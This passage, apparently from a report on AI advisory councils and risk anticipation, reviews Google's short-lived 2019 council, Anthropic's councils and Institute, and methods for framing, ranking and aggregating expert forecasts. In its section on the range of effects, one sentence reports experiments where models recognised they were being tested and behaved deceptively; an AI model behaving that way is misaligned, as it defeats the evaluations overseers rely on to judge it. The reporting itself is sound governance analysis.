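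There is little direct evidence on whether paying members improves their advice or makes it less critical, and no host seems to have compared paid and unpaid members of the same council. The form of pay probably matters more than whether members are paid. According to Quartz (2026), the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are paid for their time and service but hold no shares in the company, so they don't get richer when a risky product raises the share price. A host could also fix the fee for the whole term, so that the host can't reward agreeable members with a raise.

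Payments to a member's employer are easier to miss. Barry Friedman, the director of the Policing Project, sat on Axon's board, and his centre's staff drafted the agendas. The board disclosed both facts along with the $20,000, and said no member had objected when Axon proposed the arrangement. The centre's work made the meetings more productive. Even so, a board in this position would do well to let another member handle any dispute with the company over money.

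### Terms, confidentiality and removal

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can renew twice, so nobody can stay longer than nine years. Google appointed its council only for the rest of 2019. Short terms let a host replace people who contribute little, but if the host also decides on renewals, members who want to stay have a reason to be careful about what they say. A single longer term, or renewal by the other members, would avoid this.

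Candidates also need to know what they will be allowed to say in public. Axon's board members signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which required them to keep information about products in development confidential. They could discuss a product once Axon made it public, but could not discuss products that Axon never brought to market. That last condition is the most restrictive, because a board that talks a company out of a bad product may never be able to say so publicly. Members thought the agreements made Axon's employees more open and didn't stop members from criticising the company. Some civil rights advocates disagreed, and the agreements were one reason they were reluctant to join.

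Members can leave in protest, as nine of the eleven on Axon's board did in 2022. Removing a member should be much harder. Schuett recommends requiring a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and ruling out removal for the substance of a member's decisions. Under such a rule, a host can't remove a member for opinions that were public beforehand, so it has to decide before announcing the appointment whether it is prepared to defend that person.

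### Google's council of 2019

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Google had published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse images with AI. The council was to consider hard cases under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to hold four meetings, starting in April, and to publish a summary of the discussions.

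The eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of the drone and automation company Trumbull
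- Joanna Bryson, an AI and psychology researcher at the University of Bath
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics at the University of Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

Acquisti pulled out on 31 March. In a tweet quoted in AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019), he wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness and rights in AI but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him. He declined to explain further.

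The next day, Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, reported that they cited several of her tweets, including her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. They argued that appointing her undermined Google's position on fairness in AI. Time reported hundreds of signatures, while MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* put the number at nearly 2,500.

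Gibbens's appointment was controversial, as James's was, according to a Vox report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. She ran a drone company, and less than a year earlier Google's staff had fought over software that could make drone strikes more accurate. Other members came under pressure to justify staying on the board.

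Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council never held its planned day on face recognition, so Google did not get its advice on that subject.

Several experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted thought Google had chosen the council's members carelessly. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out that Google had published no criteria for choosing them and had barely explained what it hoped the council would achieve. Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, criticised the company for not telling members who else would be serving. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at Cal Poly, complained that the council had only one philosopher, and compared it to a council on AI law with one lawyer. Liz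 Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Fortune that staff had been asking Google to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI, and that it had done the opposite.

Some conservatives thought that Google's staff would have rejected any panel with a real range of political views. James (2019) wrote in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* that she had joined to contribute a conservative perspective and to test her thinking against members who might disagree, but had met with hostility. Nance, the head of a conservative women's organisation, argued on Fox News that Google's leaders respected only people who thought as they did. Google's explanation partly supports this reading, since the company blamed the "current environment" and not its choice of members.

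The case that Google was careless is better documented. Google could easily have published its criteria, told the members about each other and asked its staff for their views. But better preparation might not have saved James's seat. Her critics believed that her views on transgender people disqualified her from advising on fairness, and a longer explanation from Google would hardly have changed their minds. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted a different conservative, because Google closed the council without trying one. The signatories were only a small part of Google's workforce. A company that wants a range of political views on a council has to decide which views it will not accept, say so beforehand, and stand by the people it has invited.

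### Anthropic's two councils

Anthropic created two councils in 2025 and avoided this kind of dispute over fields by giving each a narrow focus. On 28 April, Anthropic (2025) named eight economists to its Economic Advisory Council, and added two more on 9 May. The members advise on AI's effects on jobs, growth and society, and help set the research agenda for the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work.

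The ten include Tyler Cowen of George Mason University; John Horton of MIT; Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who studies automation; and Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. Tomas Philipson, an emeritus professor at Chicago, was once acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers and also invests in healthcare companies. The members differ in their specialities and probably in their politics, but all have had academic careers in economics. Nine have posts at American universities, three of them at Chicago.

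No trade unionist, employer's representative or sociologist sits on the council, and no member works at an institution in a poorer country. Members do consider workers, though. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, for example, studies how employers' market power affects wages, according to the Kleinman Center's *Ioana Marinescu*. She can tell Anthropic what tends to happen to wages when a few firms dominate a local job market. A union official could add which changes union members would strike over, and would be accountable to them for that advice.

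The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council followed on 27 August 2025, with eleven members. They include former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former CIA deputy director David Cohen, and former acting secretary of defence Patrick Shanahan. Two other members ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty under Donald Trump and Jill Hruby under Joe Biden. The council therefore has members from both main American parties.

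In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) asked the council to help the United States and closely allied democracies keep a technological advantage, identify useful applications in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and deepen the company's partnerships with government. It also mentioned its $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market. Anthropic also asked members to support standards for responsible use, so winning business is not the council's only purpose.

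The council has no civil liberties campaigner, no representative of people who might be under surveillance, and nobody from the allied countries it is supposed to help. These gaps matter less if the council's job is to explain how government works, but they would matter a great deal if Anthropic later cited the council's approval as evidence that a military use was acceptable.

Some members have other interests in the field. Shanahan was on the board of the defence contractor Leidos when he joined, and Blunt was on the board of the cyber company Nightwing. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, is also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, where he helps choose Anthropic's directors. As a council member, he helps the company work more closely with government. His knowledge of defence contracts may help him choose better directors, but he would have a conflict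 of interest if those directors had to decide whether to end a contract that the council had encouraged. Anthropic could ask him to stand aside from the trustees' discussions of such a contract.

### When an adviser joins the staff

Korinek was one of the economic council's eight founding members. He described the job as guiding Anthropic's research on the economics of AI and giving feedback on its economic impact assessments, so they would "capture the full picture". In March 2026 he joined the company's staff. THE Journal's *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported he was on leave from his professorship and would study how advanced AI could reshape economic activity. Anthropic said he would lead this work within its economic research team, as one of the founding hires at its new Anthropic Institute.

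Few people know enough about this subject to advise on it well, and the same knowledge makes them good recruits. Nothing about the move suggests that Korinek had a job in mind when he joined the council, or that he softened his advice. But he went from commenting on the company's research as an unpaid adviser to helping produce it as an employee. If he kept his council seat, he would be advising on work close to his own. UVA Darden's page *Anton Korinek* lists the seat, but the page is undated, so it doesn't show whether he gave it up.

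When one adviser becomes an employee, the others learn that a job is possible, and outsiders may wonder whether the remaining members want one too. A mandate can limit this problem by requiring members to disclose job talks with the host, stop advising while the talks continue, and give up their seat on the day they accept an offer. A stricter host could ban members from taking a job with it for a year after they leave. That would reassure outsiders, but it would put off some of the few qualified people and stop the host from hiring somebody who already understands its work.

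Members' employers can create conflicts too. In 2019 Axon's board included Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI. Axon and OpenAI sold very different things, so his job there probably did little harm. But an AI developer could not safely show its plans to a member who worked for a direct competitor.

### Experts and the people affected

Even a council without conflicts of interest faces the objection that experts do not represent the people AI affects. The Google employees who opposed James wanted more than to have her replaced. In their letter, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, they asked for representatives of vulnerable communities to be "at the center of decision-making". They argued that the harms of AI fall unevenly and follow older patterns of discrimination. A panel of people unlikely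 to suffer those harms may underestimate them.

One reply is to give affected people some of the seats. In March 2019 Axon appointed Mecole Jordan, the head of a coalition of community and religious organisations, along with a law lecturer and a former police chief (Axon, 2019). Schuett argues that diversity also improves the advice, because people with different experiences are more likely to spot a risk that nobody has seen before. But one community organiser cannot speak for everyone the police stop. Axon's board admitted that it was not representative and less diverse than it should have been, and noted that any group of eleven has limits.

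Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, suggested to MIT Technology Review that Google should pay communities to review products as it develops them. This would reach more people than one or two seats on an advisory group could, and those people could comment on the products they encounter. It would be slower, and the company would still choose which communities to ask. Many reviewers could not be shown secret plans, so some of their advice would come late.

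A third reply is that an expert group shouldn't try to represent the public, and should leave the choice to institutions that do. Axon's board took this position on face recognition, recommending that no jurisdiction adopt the technology without an open, democratic process in which the public could object. This works well when a city council has to approve a purchase, but less well when a company releases an AI model worldwide in one day, because there may be no elected body with a decision to make.

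How much the objection matters depends on the group's task. A panel that estimates how many office jobs AI will replace mainly needs good economists, and it can learn about workers' experience through surveys and interviews. A panel that advises on whether a 5% risk of wrongful arrest is acceptable is judging whose interests count, and training in computer science or economics gives its members no special authority to do that.

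## Deciding what to anticipate

A group that meets for a few days a year can study only a small part of what advanced AI might do, and even a unit with thirty full-time staff has to leave things out. A group's choice of subjects determines what data it needs and which experts are worth recruiting. If every group chooses the same subjects, other effects may go unnoticed until they have caused harm.

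### The range of effects

Six broad effects come up repeatedly. One of them, the effect on jobs and incomes, gets a lot of attention. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter urging policymakers to prioritise research on AI's economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

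Misuse means people using AI to do harm, especially through computer attacks and biological weapons. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that AI is lowering the barriers to both, according to ZDNet Korea's *"인류 통제 벗어날 수도"…세계 석학들이 보낸 적색 경보*. AI helps defenders too, but *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that the costs may favour attackers.

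Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. The safety report describes experiments in which some models recognised that they were being tested and behaved deceptively. The Federation of American Scientists held a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 on the warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, and published an account of it as *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

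AI may also affect users' minds and relationships, for example if people stop checking what a chatbot tells them. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how Claude, the company's AI model, affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships.

Concentration of power can mean that a few countries, companies or people gain a lasting advantage from AI. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, looks at the balance between states. It suggests defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and says it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

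Finally, AI may speed up AI research. This is the "intelligence explosion" that AAAI's panel doubted in 2009, and one of the Anthropic Institute's four research areas.

Even popular subjects have gaps. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) says that most work on AI and computer attacks over the past three years has tested what new models can do, while reporting of what attackers actually do with them has lagged. It is building an international project to track this misuse. Twenty-two experts also included the effect of AI on power structures in different cultures in a list of under-studied topics for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society organisations.

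### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic introduced its Institute on 11 March 2026, as Ekpotu (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it as Head of Public Benefit. It started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

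They came from three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of what they can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks its effects on jobs and the economy. In its launch statement, Anthropic named two recruits besides Korinek: Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, to connect the economic research with model training. The company's Public Policy team, which works on issues where Anthropic already has a position, is separate.

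On 7 May, Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's agenda, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*. It has four areas, each with a long list of questions, such as these:

- Economic diffusion: If AI does the work of paralegals and junior analysts, how will anyone become a senior lawyer or analyst? What happens to an industry when three people can do work that used to take 300? Could governments and AI companies adjust the speed at which AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks adjust interest rates?
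- Threats and resilience: Will AI favour attackers over defenders in computer security and biology? Regulators and insurers take years to respond to change, so how can they keep up with capabilities that advance in months?
- AI systems in the wild: What happens to a society's beliefs when a large part of the population consults the same few models? Which existing laws could apply to autonomous AI agents, as naval law applies to abandoned ships?
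- AI-driven R&D: How could anyone measure the overall speed of AI research, and would the measurements give early warning that AI systems had begun to improve themselves? Who should be able to slow that process down, governments or companies?

The last area also includes a proposal for a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic says the Institute will shape the company's decisions, and expects the Institute's work to become an important source for the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

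### What the Institute's teams have published

A week after the launch, Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has since written about the spread of advanced hacking capabilities and started a service that checks open-source software for security flaws. Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 235,000 people to see whether people without formal programming experience can direct an AI agent through complex technical work.

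The largest economic project, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, appeared in September 2026. Korinek, Chad Jones and three colleagues modelled the American economy up to 2030, treating each job as a bundle of tasks. AI can leave a task unchanged, help a person do it, take it over, or create a new one. A nurse might still bathe patients, use AI to draft discharge instructions, and leave ordering supplies entirely to AI.

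The online version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, asks users for five assumptions: what AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does by itself, how much more productive it makes people, and how long displaced workers need to find a new job. The model then works out the effects on growth, wages and employment. The authors highlight three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | GDP compared with an economy without AI | Unemployment among knowledge workers | Workers' share of national income |
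|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 4.5% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 17.9% | 45.2% |

Knowledge workers here include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. Workers' share today is about 60%. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the researchers give no probabilities for the scenarios but think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 Americans in August. The typical respondent's assumptions led to something close to the substantial scenario, while about 10% held views that matched the extreme one.

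### Access, and who chooses the questions

Anthropic's main argument for the Institute is that it can use information only the builders of frontier systems have. This is a real advantage, since an outside economist could not have analysed those 400,000 Claude Code sessions unless Anthropic had shared the data.

But Anthropic also decides what the Institute studies and what it publishes. The company developed the agenda with its own staff and the Trust's trustees. It invites feedback, but gives no outside body the right to add a question. None of the published questions is about the energy AI uses or directly about how much political power AI companies will gain.

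GDP is higher in all three economic scenarios, partly because of what the model leaves out. Anthropic acknowledges that it excludes financial disruption, business cycles and possible catastrophic risks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* contrasted this with a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% over the next decade. Leaving extinction out of a model of wages is reasonable, but anyone who reads only the scenarios may not realise that a senior researcher at the same company considers a far worse future quite possible.

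Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has held back an unwelcome finding. The concern is reasonable, since Brundage left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing. Anthropic has released some uncomfortable material, including a scenario in which its own product helps push unemployment among knowledge workers to 17.9%. It also listed criticisms from outside economists that it had not yet answered. Some economists considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

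A fixed publication schedule would make selective release harder. If a company promises to publish the same employment figures every quarter, outsiders will notice when a quarter is missing. Anthropic has done part of this by promising more frequent data on how people use AI at work and by giving outside researchers a dataset on how Claude is used.

### Two groups outside the labs

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, has a council on AGI. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI safety institute, co-chair it. According to the Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page, the council published five papers between October 2025 and July 2026, on subjects including loss of control and international cooperation.

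In its May 2026 paper on timelines, the council argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive keeps delaying action, and that policymakers should concentrate on preparing instead of predicting. It recommends planning with scenarios and taking "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whether or not AGI arrives soon. This is sensible advice for cheap measures, but expensive ones still require some view of timing, because a government that might have thirty years to prepare would spend differently from one that might have three.

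The council's July paper suggests that new AI capabilities may show up in cybersecurity before they show up in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. This is plausible, because a defender can check whether a security flaw is real, whereas a test score may be a poor guide to what a model can do outside the test.

*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, offers evidence that benchmarks can give good warning too. It describes a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. The Forum also says that models' ability to find real security flaws has developed in line with the trend. Treating cybersecurity as the earlier sign currently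 seems plausible but unproven, so a group could follow both measures and record which one moves first.

The Partnership on AI's SAIGE Council covers a wider range of subjects. Its 13 members include economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, and they study AI agents, human-AI interaction, the environment, democracy and labour. The council advises the Partnership on its strategy and is supposed to help write a public roadmap, according to Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* page. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, chairs the council.

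Before the launch, the Partnership on AI asked the 22 experts who met in Chicago which subjects needed more research. Besides power structures, they named AI's effects on cognitive development and social behaviour, its use in education, and tools for assessing its environmental impact. Asking outsiders first is a good way to find gaps a company's own researchers might miss. But neither council has the Anthropic Institute's routine access to a developer's internal data.

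### Turning a worry into a question

Most of the questions on the Institute's agenda are subjects for research, with no date or number attached. That's fine for a researcher, but a host that may have to act needs a more precise question. It should have six parts:

1. An affected group, such as newly qualified accountants in Britain.
2. An effect on that group, such as lower pay or fewer jobs.
3. A date by which the effect might happen.
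4. An indicator, meaning a measurable sign, fixed in advance, that the effect has begun. The group should also say who measures it and how often.
5. A threshold, which is the value of the indicator that calls for a response.
6. An action that the host will take if the indicator reaches the threshold, with a named person responsible for it.

Careless wording can distort even an exact figure. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) opened by saying that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed within four years. The model's highest figure was 17.9%, and it applied only to the extreme scenario.

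In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States that connects thresholds to actions. The main indicator is the national unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Examples of the proposed response |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, and help for workers in the hardest-hit industries |
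| Above historical peaks | Income support for people out of work for years, with new taxes and ways of redistributing income under study |

At about 10%, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the displacement of workers, if they apply to every company. Most of the actions are for the government to take, so Anthropic can recommend them but not carry them out.

The framework does not specify which historical peak its top threshold refers to, or how long unemployment would have to stay above it. In the extreme scenario, unemployment across the whole workforce reaches 11.9%, according to Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*. That is lower than the nearly 15% American unemployment reached in April 2020. A government that watched only unemployment would therefore respond to the extreme scenario as if it were a bad recession, even though workers' share of national income had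 fallen from about 60% to 45.2%.

Anthropic advises governments to watch other signals, including wages and workers' share of income, but gives no thresholds for them. It would be easy to add one, such as starting work on the top tier's measures if workers' share fell below 55%, regardless of unemployment.

The action also has to happen when the indicator reaches the threshold. Since 1970, the United States has had a programme that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. The framework says that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across the states.

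### A worked case: entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei has warned that up to half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, according to Mediafax. His warning includes figures and a timeframe, but it doesn't define "entry-level" or what it means for a job to disappear. An advisory group could turn it into a usable question by defining those terms.

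The affected group could be Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That group leaves out older people changing careers, but economists already publish figures for it. Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the SAIGE Council, and his colleagues study these workers in a project called *Canaries in the Coal Mine*.

The effect to anticipate should be lower employment rather than redundancies, because a count of redundancies would leave out companies that stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone.

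The indicator could be the employment gap between 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs and their peers. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment was 19% lower in the exposed group. They did not find widespread displacement across the economy.

For the threshold, suppose the group chooses a gap of 25% by August 2027. If the peers' employment is 100, the young workers' is now 81, and at the threshold it would be 75:

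(81 − 75) ÷ 81 = 7.4%

If the peers' employment stayed the same, the young workers' employment would have to fall by a further 7.4% from its current level. Ordinary statistical noise might push the figure past a threshold of 20%, while a threshold of 40% could leave several years of graduates without help. The group should therefore check how much the figure has moved between past updates before choosing a threshold. It could also require two updates in a row above the threshold.

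A wider gap would not prove that AI was responsible, because high interest rates or earlier over-hiring could hit the same occupations. The group could check whether older workers in those occupations were also losing jobs, and whether the gap had grown most where companies were using AI to automate tasks. Anthropic's data on how people use Claude could help with the second check.

The action depends on the host. Anthropic's framework already urges companies that adopt AI to redesign junior roles and retrain staff. An AI developer could promise that, if the indicator reached the threshold, its directors would decide within 60 days whether to pay for trainee posts at its business customers. The finished question would be:

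*By August 2027, will employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations be at least 25% below that of their peers, so that the directors must decide within 60 days whether to fund trainee posts?*

National unemployment would be a poor indicator for this question. If these young workers made up 3% of the labour force, and a fifth of them lost their jobs and found no others, national unemployment would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. A rise from 5% to 5.6%, for example, would leave it far below Anthropic's 10% threshold.

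### Which questions come first

A group will usually have more good questions than it can pursue. It can rank them by how likely the effect in question is, how severe it would be, how long the host needs to prepare, and whether the host can do anything about it. The group can estimate likelihood by forecasting. Severity depends on how many people the effect would hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could reverse it.

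How highly a risk ranks can depend on how far ahead people look. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to judge the severity of 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, as Goldstuck (2026) reported in *AI climbs the WEF risk ladder as trust erodes*. A group that looked only two years ahead might drop the subject.

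Lead time can justify early work on a distant risk. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* stresses that people have to develop the plans and tools for a crisis long before it arrives. Anthropic puts its proposed investment accounts in the lowest tier because money invested early has more time to grow. A group can find the latest safe starting date by subtracting the preparation time from the date it expects the harm. If a trainee scheme takes 18 months to set up and young workers might need it in August 2027, the host should have started by February 2026. The host would then need a lower threshold for starting preparations than for launching the scheme.

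The last test is whether the host can act. The following judgements are invented, but they show how an advisory group at an AI company might compare three questions over the next three years:

| Possible effect | Likelihood | Severity | Time to prepare | Can the company act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employment gap for young workers passes 25% | 50% | Serious, partly reversible | 18 months | Partly, through its customers |
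| Criminals use its model to shut down a hospital network | 20% | Severe, with possible deaths | 6 months | Yes, by restricting access and monitoring use |
| One country gains lasting military dominance through AGI | 5% | Extreme, perhaps irreversible | Many years | Very little alone |

The scenario about young workers is the most likely, while military dominance would be the most severe. The company should probably start with the hospital attack, because the harm would be severe and the company could do a lot to prevent it. A foreign ministry might put military dominance first. The company's group should still refer that question to a government, because a catastrophe is just as important when the company can't prevent it.

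Many organisations score likelihood and severity from one to five and multiply the scores. This is quick, but it gives a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5). A table with a written reason for each judgement takes longer to prepare, but it gives the host much more reasoning to challenge.

Such rankings tend to favour effects that people can already measure. Economists have decades of employment figures, but there is no agreed measure of how much critical thinking declines when people rely on AI. Where no such measure exists, the group may first need to pay for a baseline survey while many people still rarely use AI and can be compared with daily users.

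## Collecting and combining expert forecasts

A group that ranks possible effects by likelihood needs likelihood estimates from its members. If the members discuss each effect until they agree, their final estimate may depend more on who spoke first than on what they know, although this method is quick and most people enjoy it.

### How discussion distorts a forecast

The first number anyone mentions pulls later ones towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune before asking people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question, so a number from a respected colleague, which at least looks like evidence, may have a stronger effect.

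People also defer to rank. In the 1950s the psychologist E. Paul Torrance set problems for American bomber crews and found that a crew was more likely to accept a correct answer from its pilot than from its gunner. An advisory group might similarly give more weight to a former minister's forecast than to that of a young researcher who has tested the model.

Some of what group members know never comes up in discussion. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the facts, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers split his good points among the four students, so that nobody saw them all, fewer than a quarter of the groups picked him. These groups still had all the facts between them, but they mostly discussed the ones every member already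 knew.

Vague wording can also hide disagreement. Two members may both call an attack "quite likely" and think they agree, although one means 30% and the other 80%.

### The Delphi method, round by round

In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at RAND in the 1950s. In the experiment they published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest by the end.

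A group of eight could do the following by email over two or three weeks:

1. A facilitator, who does not forecast, writes the question with a date, definitions and any relevant past figures, and tries it out on somebody outside the group.
2. Each member privately sends a probability and the reasons for it. Nobody has heard a number yet, so nobody has an anchor.
3. The facilitator sends everyone all the numbers and reasons without names. Members can't defer to the professor if they don't know which answer is hers, and a fact that only one member knew now reaches the rest.
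4. Members revise their answers or keep them. Anyone far from the middle explains why, and anyone who moves says what changed their mind.
5. If the numbers are still moving, the facilitator runs another round, then combines the final answers by a rule the group chose at the start.

In such a small group, members may recognise a colleague's favourite argument, so the facilitator should paraphrase the arguments. Members may also drift towards the median just because it is the median. A member who lowers a forecast from 80% to 40% without being able to name a new fact or argument has probably given in to the group. So a narrowing range, like the one Dalkey and Helmer saw, doesn't show that the answers are getting better.

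Experts can use the method to rate severity as well as likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The researchers described each level of severity in detail, covering physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, and harm to things like rights and democracy. Without such descriptions, an economist and a biosecurity expert could both choose "severe" and have very different events in mind.

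### Is Delphi more accurate?

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with simpler methods. In twelve studies, Delphi groups beat the plain average of people who had not interacted; they lost in two and tied in two. They beat groups that talked freely in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Rowe and Wright warned that the laboratory versions differed a lot from the original method, for example in the participants' expertise and the feedback they got.

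Graefe and Armstrong later compared four methods in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (2011). They recruited 227 people, formed eleven groups for each method, and asked ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. Delphi did as well as face-to-face meetings on eight questions and better on two, and it was more accurate than a plain average of individual estimates. Participants preferred meeting in person.

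So Delphi probably helps, but not by a lot, and nobody has checked it on forecasts of AI decades ahead, because nobody knows the answers yet. I would expect much of the benefit

 to come from the private first answers, which cost almost nothing. A group with only an hour can write its numbers down before anyone speaks, discuss them, and then write them down again.

### Three ways to combine seven forecasts

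In an invented example, seven members estimate the chance that criminals will use the host's model to shut down a hospital network within three years. Their final answers are 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 80%.

The median is the middle answer, 20%. The mean is the sum divided by seven:

(5 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 80) ÷ 7 = 195 ÷ 7 = 27.9%

For the geometric mean of the odds, the facilitator turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 4. The next steps are to multiply the seven odds together, take the seventh root, and turn the result back into a probability:

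(0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.1111 × 0.25 × 0.4286 × 0.6667 × 4)^(1/7) = 0.293

0.293 ÷ (1 + 0.293) = 22.7%

The median suits a group that worries about mistaken or tactical forecasts. If the member at 80% had misread the question, or had picked a high number to frighten the directors, the median would still be 20%. Its main drawback is that it would also still be 20% if that member knew something the others didn't.

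Taking the mean of the forecasts gives every member some influence. It also suits questions with several possible outcomes, because the averaged probabilities add up to 100%, which medians may not. But the average tends to be too cautious. Even if each member is well calibrated, meaning that events they put at 20% happen about 20% of the time, the average of their forecasts generally isn't.

The geometric mean of the odds is better for rare events, if members have thought carefully about small probabilities, because it reflects the large difference between 1% and 0.1%. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a report doubles every member's odds, the group's odds double too, from 0.293 to 0.586, which is a probability of 37%. Its weakness is that one careless extreme answer can change the result a lot. A single answer of 0% makes the group's forecast 0%, and if the member at 5% had written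 0.1%, the result would have dropped from 23% to 14%, while the mean would have fallen by less than one point.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Method | Forecast | Score if the attack happens | Score if it doesn't |
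|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 22.7% | 0.598 | 0.051 |
| Mean | 27.9% | 0.520 | 0.078 |

Because the mean is higher than the median, it scores best if the attack happens, and the median scores best if it doesn't. One event can't show which method is better. Over many similar questions, the mean would beat the median if such events happened more than about 24% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

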